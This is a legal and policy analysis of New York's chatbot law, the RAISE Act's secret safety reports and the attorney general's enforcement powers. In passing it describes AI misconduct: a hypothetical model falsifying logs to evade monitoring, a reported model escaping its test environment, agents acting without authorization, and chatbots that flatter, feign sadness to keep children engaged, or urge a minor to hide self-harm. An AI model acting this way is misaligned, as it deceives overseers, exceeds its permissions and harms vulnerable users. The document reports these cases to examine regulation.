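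Some of the twelve features are vaguer than others. "Deceptive as to minors", in (g), probably isn't vague, even though it sounds loose. Its definition refers to outputs with a "capacity or tendency to deceive", which closely follows the test New York courts have applied for decades when the attorney general sues a business for fraud, so lawyers can consult those cases. No comparable body of law exists for "flattery or sycophancy", and in everyday use the difference between flattery and encouragement depends on whether the praise is deserved.

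The rule on engagement, (k), has a different defect. It is circular, as the Business Council rightly says. It covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, but the law doesn't say what guardrails a chatbot must have. A company with strict guardrails can therefore violate the rule more easily than one with none.

New York could ask a court to read the chatbot law narrowly, as the Court of Appeals did with the Hateful Conduct Law. Most obviously, the court could interpret "design features" to mean that an operator breaks the law only by building a chatbot to flatter people. This reading would exclude most of the absurd examples. It would also make violations harder to prove, since investigators would need evidence from inside the company.

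The method has limits, though. The three dissenting judges in *Volokh* thought the majority had in effect removed the definition of hateful conduct from the Hateful Conduct Law. They warned that the resulting uncertainty "increases the risk of arbitrary and abusive enforcement", according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). Their concern would be stronger here, because a reading that exempts opinions a user asked for would contradict the words "prompted or unprompted", which only the legislature can remove.

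The attorney general could issue regulations that define terms and give examples more quickly than a court could. That would help companies know what the rules require, but it wouldn't fix a restriction that is clear and unconstitutional.

### Do the age checks burden adults too much?

Even if New York may keep a chatbot feature from minors, it must still justify making adults prove their age to use it. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for online pornography in *Paxton*, and the state will argue that the same reasoning applies to chatbots. An adult who passes the check once can then use features such as flattery without further restriction.

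The Supreme Court's reasoning in the Texas case weakens the comparison. The Court called the burden on adults incidental because the law targeted material that states may keep from children. If minors have a right to hear a chatbot's opinion about the voting age, the age check isn't incidental to a valid ban, and the state has to justify the check itself. Age checks for general speech may also be harder to defend. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law for social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was likely unconstitutional.

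New York's case is stronger because adults who refuse the check may still get a limited version, and some of the permitted checks require very little. A court worried about adults giving up their anonymity will want to know how often companies use those easier checks, but there is no record yet.

NetChoice's lawsuit over the SAFE for Kids Act could soon affect this question, because the chatbot law uses that act's age-check rules. But a win for NetChoice wouldn't necessarily end age checks for chatbots, because the chatbot law has its own fallback. A ruling that age checks violate the rights of adults would damage the chatbot law far more than a ruling against only the act's limits on feeds.

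### The state's best reply

New York's best answer is that it is stopping companies from selling children a machine that pretends to care about them, not censoring ideas. Hochul said no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The sponsor's memo, in Brinsa's summary, describes chatbots that act sad when a young user tries to leave, so that the child feels guilty and stays. A company profits from the child's false belief that the chatbot is sad, and a child is less able than an adult to see through the pretense.

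The Supreme Court has held that a lie doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, but it has also recognized that the state can punish lies told to gain money or another benefit. New York's rules also leave nearly every subject open, so a 15-year-old can still ask a chatbot about abortion, religion or war and get a full answer.

The reply applies very well to posing as a person, (a) and (g). It also applies well to (b) when the chatbot claims to be a girlfriend or a therapist, but poorly when it calls itself a math tutor, which may imply a professional relationship but deceives nobody. The reply is also strong on emotional appeals, which make up half of (c). The chatbot that feigns sadness is a clear example.

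The state hardly needs the argument about deception for the serious harms in (i), (j) and (l), because few judges will want to protect a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old to hide self-harm from her parents. The state's case is weaker where the rules restrict fiction or affect adults who haven't passed an age check.

Unprompted questions about feelings and the use of old personal information are harder cases. Both can build the false intimacy that worries the legislature, and a product that brings up a child's painful memories to keep her talking is a reasonable target. But a reminder about a peanut allergy is not deceptive. New York could much more easily defend a rule against using personal information to encourage attachment than the rule it wrote.

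The reply is weakest on personal opinions. The state can say that a chatbot has no opinions, so every "I think" is a small deception. But that argument would also have justified the pronoun ban, which the legislature dropped. Most teenagers who ask a chatbot which of two essays is better know that they are asking a machine, and a clear disclosure would inform those who don't. The free-speech group FIRE, which helps represent Volokh, argues that states are repeating with chatbots the mistakes that got their social media laws blocked. I think FIRE is right about this restriction.

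The restriction on flattery is harder to judge than it first appears, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can endanger someone who believes that they are worthless or that their family is plotting against them. The first draft addressed that danger by restricting flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The legislature then extended the restriction to harmless compliments, which could lead a court to strike down the whole restriction while keeping the rest of the law under its severability clause.

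## Which AI safety reports are secret, and who can see them?

Under the RAISE Act, the public cannot see reports of critical safety incidents or the summaries that large developers must send the state about the risks of using their own models internally. Developers must publish other documents, including a report on each new frontier model they release.

Both kinds of secret report go to DIGIT, not to the ASSET unit. DIGIT can choose to send the attorney general a copy, but the act gives her no right to demand one.

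Descriptions of the act written in 2025 are often out of date because the final version, printed by the New York State Senate as S8828, repeals and replaces the original text. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Which companies have which duties

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. The revenue test for large developers counts revenue from the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

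The threshold measures computing power, not danger. A model trained with less is outside the act, however capable it is.

Frieth's article of 23 November blurs the duties of all frontier developers with those of large ones. The act separates them:

| Duty | Who has it | Can the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | Yes |
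| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | No |
| Register with the state | Large developers | DIGIT publishes a list of those registered |

A startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must therefore report an incident, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or send regular summaries. The act's civil penalties for failing to report don't apply to it either.

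The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has already opened registration, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. The RAISE Act doesn't exempt these filings from the Freedom of Information Law, so a journalist could request them, though that law's ordinary exceptions would still apply.

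### What developers must publish

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about that risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

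The framework must also cover outside testing, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

The report on each new model is less informative. Smaller developers only have to list details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

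Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The bigger gap is that a developer must publish a model report only when it makes the model available to outsiders, not when it keeps the model for its own use. Narayan notes that frontier companies often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The public will be able to read how a large company plans to manage the risks of internal use, but only DIGIT will receive the summaries of what the company found.

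From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The act requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, but not to publish it. One sentence of the act exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity" from the Freedom of Information Law. Read alone, that would cover the annual report. In context it almost certainly means incident reports and internal-use summaries, so the annual report should be available on request. DIGIT could avoid the argument by posting the report online.

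### Following one report through the state

Suppose engineers at a large developer discover at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an unreleased model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide its actions from the company's monitoring. Nobody has been hurt.

Most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident without any of these counts only if the model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the engineers conclude on Monday morning that this is what happened, the report takes the following route:

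1. The company must report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It has 72 hours from the time it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
2. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved.
3. DIGIT must review the report. Members of the public may report incidents too, but DIGIT can choose whether to review those.
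4. DIGIT may send the report to other government bodies, taking account of factors such as its severity and any continuing risk. It must at least consider sending it to the attorney general.
5. The incident later contributes to the figures in an annual report.

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

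The company decides whether an event qualifies, which is the first and most important decision. KQED reported in July that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after it escaped an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When nobody is hurt, an escape like that qualifies only if the model deceived its developer and the increase in catastrophic risk was large enough. If the company decides an event doesn't qualify, it files no report, and DIGIT may never hear of the event.

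DIGIT also needs staff who can judge what it receives. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act makes large developers share the office's running costs, so money may be less of a problem than finding people who understand frontier models.

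### Can the attorney general obtain the reports?

The Attorney General can see the reports if DIGIT sends them. The act says that DIGIT may transmit reports to other bodies "at their discretion", but it is unclear whose discretion this means. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), reads it as the department's. That reading is more natural because the sentence goes on to list what should be considered before sending a report.

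The original act would have required developers to send the attorney general's office a copy of their safety plans, according to JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles. Under the final version, she reads the same published framework as the public.

The attorney general could still demand an incident report from the company itself during an investigation, using general powers that predate the act, but she would first need a reason to investigate. Her office is supposed to sue large developers that fail to report, yet DIGIT holds the records of who has reported. If a newspaper describes a serious incident at an AI company, the ASSET unit will have to ask DIGIT whether the company filed a report.

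The two offices could deal with this by agreeing that DIGIT will forward every incident report. The act allows that, and the copies would remain exempt from the Freedom of Information Law. Critics who think James already has too much power might prefer the current separation, but it makes the law harder to enforce.

### Could the reports contain information about users?

The phrase "secret reports" can suggest two different problems. The public may be unable to check what companies and the state are doing, or the state may be quietly collecting information about people who use AI. Publishing the reports to address the first problem can make the second worse, because it would expose any user they mention.

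The act doesn't require user data in either kind of report. Companies don't have to provide a name, an account or a conversation for any of the four items in an incident report, and the internal-use summaries are about the company's own use of its models.

But the act doesn't keep user data out of the reports either. If someone used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the developer's report might well name that person or quote the chats. DIGIT could then pass the report to other agencies, including the police. The act says DIGIT may consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and a developer's cybersecurity when it shares reports, but it doesn't mention users' privacy.

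DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit staff access to reports about internal use, but the act has no equivalent rule for reports of incidents that involve outside users, which are the most likely to identify somebody. JD Supra noted that the original act let companies redact published documents to protect employee or customer privacy. The final version no longer allows redaction on that ground, although a company could still redact information that another privacy law requires it to protect.

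The act lacks a safeguard for users' personal information in these reports, but it doesn't make companies monitor conversations, and it defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that few reports are likely to involve an ordinary user. DIGIT could write regulations telling developers to leave out names and chat logs unless officials need them to understand or stop the danger.

### The case for confidentiality

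Security is the best reason to keep incident reports from the public. A useful report may explain how a model got around its controls or how someone stole it, and the weakness may still exist 72 hours later. Publishing the details could help others repeat the attack. Reports may also reveal to competitors how a company trains or tests its models.

Supporters of confidentiality can also argue that companies will be more candid in private. If every report became a news story, lawyers would write the reports, and managers would look for reasons why an event didn't need to be reported. This concern is realistic because the company decides which events qualify.

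The act's introductory findings (New York State Senate, 2026) link public access to information with trust and accountability, but describe incident reporting as a way to keep the government informed. The secrecy is therefore a deliberate, visible part of the law.

These reasons justify less secrecy than the act provides:

- **The exemption covers whole reports.** For published documents, the act lets companies redact sensitive passages and makes them explain why. It could have used the same approach for incident reports. The Freedom of Information Law already allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger safety or computer security, so the extra exemption mainly protects the rest, including anything that is merely embarrassing.
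- **It never expires.** A company might need secrecy while it fixes a weakness, but hardly ten years later.
- **It offers companies limited reassurance.** DIGIT can give a report to the attorney general, who can sue. A company worried about what it puts in writing may fear that more than a newspaper.

Companies have also shown that some disclosure is safe. Mission Local reported in September that, after Hugging Face was broken into in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publicized further incidents in which their agents acted without authorization. But the companies chose what to disclose and when, and OpenAI gave little to members of Congress who demanded key records.

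The industry's voluntary system doesn't give the public much information either. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that details of how the companies use the agreement were unclear. A compulsory report is an improvement on that, even if only officials can read it.

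The complaint that the public can't check the state is harder to answer. Suppose DIGIT receives a serious report and does nothing. The public won't see the report, and if there are only two or three incidents in a year, the annual summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the companies. Legislators will get the same summary, and DIGIT can send them full reports but doesn't have to.

The exemption limits what people can obtain from the state, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own report. DIGIT may consider new publication requirements, including requirements to publish information after an incident. It could use this power to make developers publish an account of each incident once they have fixed the problem, with redactions where necessary. That would answer most of Reclaim The Net's objection without a new law and without revealing weaknesses that can still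 be exploited.

### How California handles its reports

Reclaim The Net's objection applies about equally to California's SB 53, the model for New York's final text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that the RAISE Act directly copies the California law in many places and borrows its definition of a critical safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, Hochul's amendments brought the two laws closer, but the laws still differ in ways that matter to developers.

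In California, AI safety reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't get them through records requests and that even the versions legislators and the governor see may be redacted. SB 53 also exempts certain reports made by AI companies' employees from records requests, according to the bill's text in the legal database Counsel Stack.

| | New York | California |
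|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another schedule that DIGIT agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule that the developer specifies |
| Who else may receive reports | "Other governmental entities"; DIGIT must consider the attorney general | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
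| Weighing secrecy before sharing | DIGIT may consider the risks | Officials must "strongly consider" the risks |
| First annual summary | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

The California deadline comes from an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The date of the first summary comes from *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, an official list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature.

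New York gets its reports sooner than California does and has more control over how often companies send summaries. Its looser sharing rule helps officials in other agencies but gives companies and users less protection. California's first annual summary is due on the day the RAISE Act takes effect, so New Yorkers should soon have some idea of how much they can learn from an anonymized report.

The copying also seems to have caused a mistake. New York exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421 of its act, but section 1422 contains the duty to send them. California's equivalent duty is in section 22757.12, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page shows, and the state's exemption correctly cites that section. New York's drafters apparently moved the duty and forgot to update the reference.

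Someone could request a developer's quarterly summaries and argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A court would probably reject that argument, since the act also requires DIGIT to let companies submit the summaries "confidentially". The legislature should still correct the exemption.

### Sharing reports with other states

In the online legal publication Lawfare in September, Narayan proposed that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, and the RAISE Act lets it send reports to "other governmental entities" without limiting these to New York, so the state could start sharing reports without new legislation.

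The proposal would partly answer the complaint that nobody can check DIGIT. An official in another state might notice a pattern that DIGIT missed, or ask why it took no action. But the public still wouldn't see anything, and any personal information in a report would reach more people.

Confidentiality could also become less certain if New York shares reports with other states, because its exemption covers them only under its own Freedom of Information Law. California exempts incident reports submitted to its emergency office under SB 53, but that exemption might not cover a report sent by New York. Other states may have no exemption for AI reports. Other exceptions, such as those for trade secrets, might apply, but the states would need to settle this before sharing anything sensitive.

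The federal government may eventually receive many of the same reports. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. If DIGIT accepts a federal standard for incident reports, developers that follow it must send DIGIT a copy of each report when they submit it to the federal authorities. Federal records law would determine who could see the federal copy.

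### Is the state's own AI project exempt?

Reclaim The Net is right that the RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for academic research. This exemption has no conditions. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only for academic research on AI models.

Hochul launched Empire AI, but it is not entirely the state's own project. Its ten members include private universities such as Columbia and Cornell, and it has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Its newest computer, at the University at Buffalo, cost $40 million, and more than 300 research projects are already waiting to use it.

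That computer is unlikely to produce a frontier model from scratch. Suppose $40 million buys 1,000 of the best chips, and each sustains 10^15 operations a second. Together they would perform 10^18 operations a second and take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the act's threshold, while the other projects waited. But a much larger facility due by the end of 2027 could change this.

A team that fine-tuned a very large model released by someone else could also arguably have trained a frontier model, even if it did little computing itself, because the act's threshold counts the original training run as well as later changes. Most such teams would be at universities, where the exemption for academic research already covers them.

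Even without the exemption, Empire AI probably wouldn't have the heaviest duties, because its $500 million is total funding, not annual revenue. It also wouldn't become a frontier developer by helping to test other companies' models. A new state-backed center at Binghamton University plans to use Empire AI's computing power for such testing, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

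The exemption therefore makes little difference today. It would matter only if Empire AI trained a frontier model, but that model could escape its developers' control as easily as a company's could, and the state should have to report such an incident too.

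## What powers does the attorney general gain?

The attorney general gained no new legal powers from the ASSET unit, which James created by announcement, not legislation. The unit adds staff to use the powers her office already has, although StateScoop described it as "another layer of oversight".

Some recent laws give the attorney general new powers. The chatbot law brings much larger penalties and lets her add to the list of restricted features herself, so "expansive new powers" describes that law fairly. The phrase exaggerates the RAISE Act, which lets her seek fairly modest fines and leaves the rule-writing to DIGIT. Some of the broadest powers she could use against an AI company are decades old.

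| Source | In force | What the attorney general may do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Law, section 63(12) | Since 1956 | Investigate and sue over repeated fraud or illegality in any business |
| General Business Law, section 349 | Since 1970 | Investigate and sue over deceptive business practices |
| Law on AI companions | Since November 2025 | Seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| FAIR Business Practices Act | Since February 2026 | Use section 349 against unfair and abusive practices as well |
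| ASSET unit | Since November 2026 | Nothing she couldn't do before |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Chatbot law | From January or, more likely, June 2027 | Seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of some data and algorithms; restrict more features by regulation |

### What the office could already do

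Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law (*General Duties*, 2025) lets the attorney general go to court over "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. The law defines these terms broadly, so conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, and fraud includes concealment and unconscionable contract terms. She can subpoena documents and witnesses before she sues. She then needs to give only five days' notice before asking a judge to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages.

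*Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes the law as an obscure statute that became famous when James used it against Donald Trump. Vacco was New York's attorney general in the 1990s. The paper lists nursing homes and debt relief companies among the statute's recent targets. The statute doesn't mention technology, but it covers an AI company that repeatedly breaks the law just as it covers a nursing home.

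Section 349 prohibits deceptive business practices and itself authorizes the attorney general to issue subpoenas. With the governor's approval, the attorney general can also open an inquiry into matters of public peace, safety or justice. A witness who reveals information from such an inquiry without permission commits a misdemeanor. For objections to official secrecy, this rule may be a better starting point than the RAISE Act.

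### How the FAIR Business Practices Act widened section 349

Since 17 February 2026, section 349 has covered unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is abusive if it interferes with someone's ability to understand a product's terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of their ignorance of the risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the business.

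The attorney general could argue that a chatbot which acts sad when a child tries to leave takes unreasonable advantage of someone who can't protect their own interests. She could bring that case now, before the chatbot law takes effect, and could still bring it if a court struck that law down. The chatbot company's First Amendment defense would be much the same either way.

The law firm Venable writes in *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025) that the act gives the attorney general "materially broader discretion to shape marketplace conduct" because it relies more on her judgment of what is fair than on detailed rules. When James announced the act, her examples included lending, debt collection and fees, and AI was not her main focus.

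The act is narrower than the version Hochul first signed. The February version, New York General Business Law's *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026), included a sentence that let the attorney general sue whether or not a practice was "consumer-oriented", as Orrick had reported. Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to remove that sentence, and she signed the amendment on 27 March.

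*Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (Cubita and Turetsky, 2026) explains that the amendment preserves the courts' old limit and gives a company ten calendar days, instead of five business days, to argue against a lawsuit before the attorney general files it. The limit makes little difference for a chatbot that millions of people use, but it could matter if an AI developer misled a single hospital while negotiating a contract. Cubita and Turetsky still think the act significantly expanded the attorney general's authority, and they expect her to use it often.

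Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the consumer is a senior citizen. Unlike the chatbot law, section 349 also gives companies a complete defense if their conduct is subject to federal agency rules and complies with them. New federal rules on AI could therefore weaken section 349 even if Congress never overrides state law.

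### What the chatbot law adds

Under section 1802 of the New York State Senate text, the attorney general can sue when it "appears" to her that someone has broken the chatbot law or is about to. She can seek penalties, restitution, damages and the company's profits from the violation. She can also ask the court to order the company to stop, which Levy noted could mean shutting the chatbot down. Unlike section 349, the law doesn't require her to warn the company first.

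Companies can't easily escape liability. Terms of service that ask users to waive it are void, and a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they set up their corporate structure to avoid paying. The law is less clear on whether the attorney general can pursue executives personally. It defines a "responsible party", which includes any individual who controls a company's compliance, but the term appears nowhere else in the law and looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

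A court can order a company to destroy "unlawfully obtained data" and any algorithm trained on it. This remedy is unusual, but the Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data.

The harshness of the remedy depends on which data counts as unlawfully obtained. If only data from age checks counts, a company might lose face-scanning software that it improperly trained on users' selfies, which seems fair. But the attorney general could also argue that a company unlawfully obtained every conversation a 15-year-old had with a chatbot posing as her boyfriend. If the company had used those conversations to train its main model, destroying the model would cost far more than most fines. No court has interpreted this part of the law.

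Civil libertarians have most reason to dislike the attorney general's power to add restricted features. By regulation, she may restrict any other design feature that "simulates companionship" or an interpersonal relationship, or that is deceptive to minors. She might restrict a warm voice, an animated face or a habit of using the user's first name. The restriction would also apply to adults who haven't passed an age check, and no legislator would have voted on it. She couldn't use this power to ban a political topic, because discussing a topic doesn't simulate companionship.

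Supporters can rightly reply that companies change chatbots faster than the legislature can amend a statute, so a list of restricted features fixed in 2026 could soon be easy to evade. A safer law would have let the attorney general restrict new features temporarily and required the legislature to confirm the restrictions.

**Taking complaints.** The law also requires the office to run a website where the public can report violations. The website adds little power, since people can already complain to the attorney general, but it will probably bring her more cases.

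### How $25,000 per violation could add up

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to 10,000 New Yorkers without checking their ages, and the chatbot flatters each of them three times a week for four weeks. The company has broken the law, but the law doesn't say how many times:

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each day the feature was on | 28 | $700,000 |
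| Each user | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Each flattering reply | 120,000 | $3 billion |

The wording best supports counting each user as a separate violation, because the law prohibits providing unsafe features "to a covered user". The company would argue that it provided one feature and so committed one violation. Courts have not settled the question. The legislature could have avoided it by setting the penalty by the day, as the 2025 law on AI companions does. Under that law, a four-week violation would cost at most $420,000.

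All these figures are maximums, and the judge decides the amount. An award of $3 billion for compliments seems very unlikely. The state and federal constitutions also prohibit excessive fines. In August 2025 a divided state appeals court threw out a penalty of about half a billion dollars in James's case against Trump, which was excessive according to the lead opinion. The court left the finding of fraud in place, and both sides appealed.

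A company deciding whether to settle still has to consider the maximum it could owe. A small developer might accept almost any terms to avoid even a slight chance of owing $250 million.

### Smaller penalties under the RAISE Act

Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the attorney general can seek RAISE Act penalties only from large developers. She can do so if a developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
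- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- doesn't follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Since a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is always less than 0.2% of revenue. If courts count violations of the chatbot law by user, a company whose chatbot flattered 40 people could owe as much as one that failed to report that a frontier model had escaped its control and killed someone.

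The attorney general also can't add to developers' duties, because DIGIT writes the regulations. But the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws, so section 63(12) may fill some gaps. If a smaller frontier developer repeatedly failed to report incidents, the attorney general could argue that these failures were repeated illegal acts and ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### The appeal to AI workers

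In September 2026, two months before she announced the unit, James issued an alert asking people who work in AI to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. They can report confidentially or anonymously through a secure website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a Fingerlakes1.com report. James did not name a company or announce an investigation in the alert.

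Besides the RAISE Act, the office cited the SHIELD Act (the state's data security law) and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal law against hacking). A state attorney general can't bring federal criminal charges, but the office believes its civil authority extends to violations of federal law. It is probably relying on section 63(12), which covers illegal acts in business and isn't limited to violations of state law.

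Tips could make up for a weakness in the RAISE Act, which leaves companies to decide whether they must report an event. An engineer who thinks an employer wrongly failed to report one can now go directly to the attorney general's office, which can sue. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so the engineer would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

A rival or a resentful former employee could make a false anonymous report, though it would prove nothing in court without other evidence. An honest employee might expose users' conversations by sending them to show what a chatbot did. The office could reduce that risk by telling people to remove names and anything else that identifies a user.

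### Enforcing laws she helped write

James's office helped develop the chatbot bill that Gonzalez introduced. When the bill was introduced, James said there was "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots exposed too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Tech Oversight saw it as a strength that lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates wrote the bill instead of the industry. James's office also helped draft the RAISE Act, according to the September alert, and James herself proposed the FAIR Business Practices Act.

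An attorney general's enforcement experience can improve a law, but if she helped write it, she may think the wording is clearer than it is and be slow to admit that a restriction was a mistake. James has less opportunity to misuse settlement money. State law generally bars her from agreeing to a settlement that lets her office, the company or anyone else decide how to spend the payment, so she can't direct a company's money to groups she favors. The law does allow restitution to victims.

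When the legislature dropped users' right to sue from the chatbot bill, it left all enforcement to the attorney general. This benefited companies, which now face one possible plaintiff under the law instead of thousands. Restoring users' right to sue would reduce her role in enforcement, but it would expose companies to far more lawsuits over the same vague restrictions.

### Could she use the powers politically?

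Almost any chatbot that hasn't checked its users' ages will sometimes flatter them or offer an opinion. The attorney general will therefore have far more possible targets than she can pursue. She could sue a company whose chatbot gives political answers she dislikes, leave its competitors alone, and mention only flattery in the complaint.

Both sides can cite James's record. By Gibson Dunn's account, much of her office's work in 2025 was ordinary consumer protection, including cases against payday lenders, gyms and car dealers. The office also joined or led coalitions against the Trump administration's policies. Critics point to her lawsuit against Trump, whom she had promised to investigate during her 2018 campaign. The appeals court upheld the finding of fraud in that lawsuit, so the case is hard to dismiss as purely political.

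James has also written to technology companies about election misinformation. These letters don't compel companies to act, and officials are free to urge them to. But James can subpoena and sue the companies she writes to, and most false statements about politics are lawful. Gibson Dunn reports that in 2025 her cease-and-desist letters effectively shut down 26 alleged online sweepstakes casinos in New York. A letter that made a company remove lawful political posts would be much more troubling than those, because illegal gambling isn't protected speech.

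The Supreme Court limited such pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), holding unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The official in that case used to run New York's Department of Financial Services, which now includes DIGIT.

### When an investigation is the punishment

An attorney general's investigation can hurt a speaker long before any lawsuit. In November 2023, the company behind X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had criticized the platform. On the same day, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, began investigating the group under the state's deceptive practices law, which is comparable to New York's section 349. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), he called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization"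 and encouraged other attorneys general to examine its conduct. He then demanded a wide range of documents.

Missouri's attorney general made a similar demand. By late 2024 federal courts had temporarily blocked both demands as likely retaliation for the group's speech, according to a later D.C. Circuit (2025) order. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling against Texas. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that there was "uncontested evidence of Paxton's retaliatory motive", San Antonio Current reported. Judge Karen Henderson agreed that the group had suffered harm, but she based this on the damage to its professional associations, not on any chilling effect, according to Courthouse News.

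This precedent helps most when an official states the motive openly, as Paxton did in a press release and an interview. An attorney general who disliked a chatbot's politics but spoke only about protecting children would leave much less evidence of that motive.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, New Jersey's Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed a religious anti-abortion pregnancy center for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. The state wanted to contact some donors to find out whether the center had misled them into thinking it provided abortions, according to *Supreme Court* (2026), a post on the legal blog Religion Clause. AM 920 The Answer's *Supreme Court sides with anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* notes that the American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed the center's First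 Amendment concerns.

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the center could challenge the subpoena in federal court. By then the case was called *First Choice v. Davenport*, after New Jersey's new attorney general. No state court had yet ordered the center to comply. But according to a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the subpoena had already burdened the center's freedom of association by deterring donors.

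King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) presents the ruling as a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a government subpoena. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* notes that the Court didn't decide whether the subpoena was valid. A company that gets into federal court must still show why the demand is unlawful.

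An AI company could cite both cases if James publicly attacked its chatbot's political views and then demanded its internal rules for answering political questions. Neither case would help much against a routine subpoena for age-check records, unless the company could show that the demand burdened someone's speech or associations.

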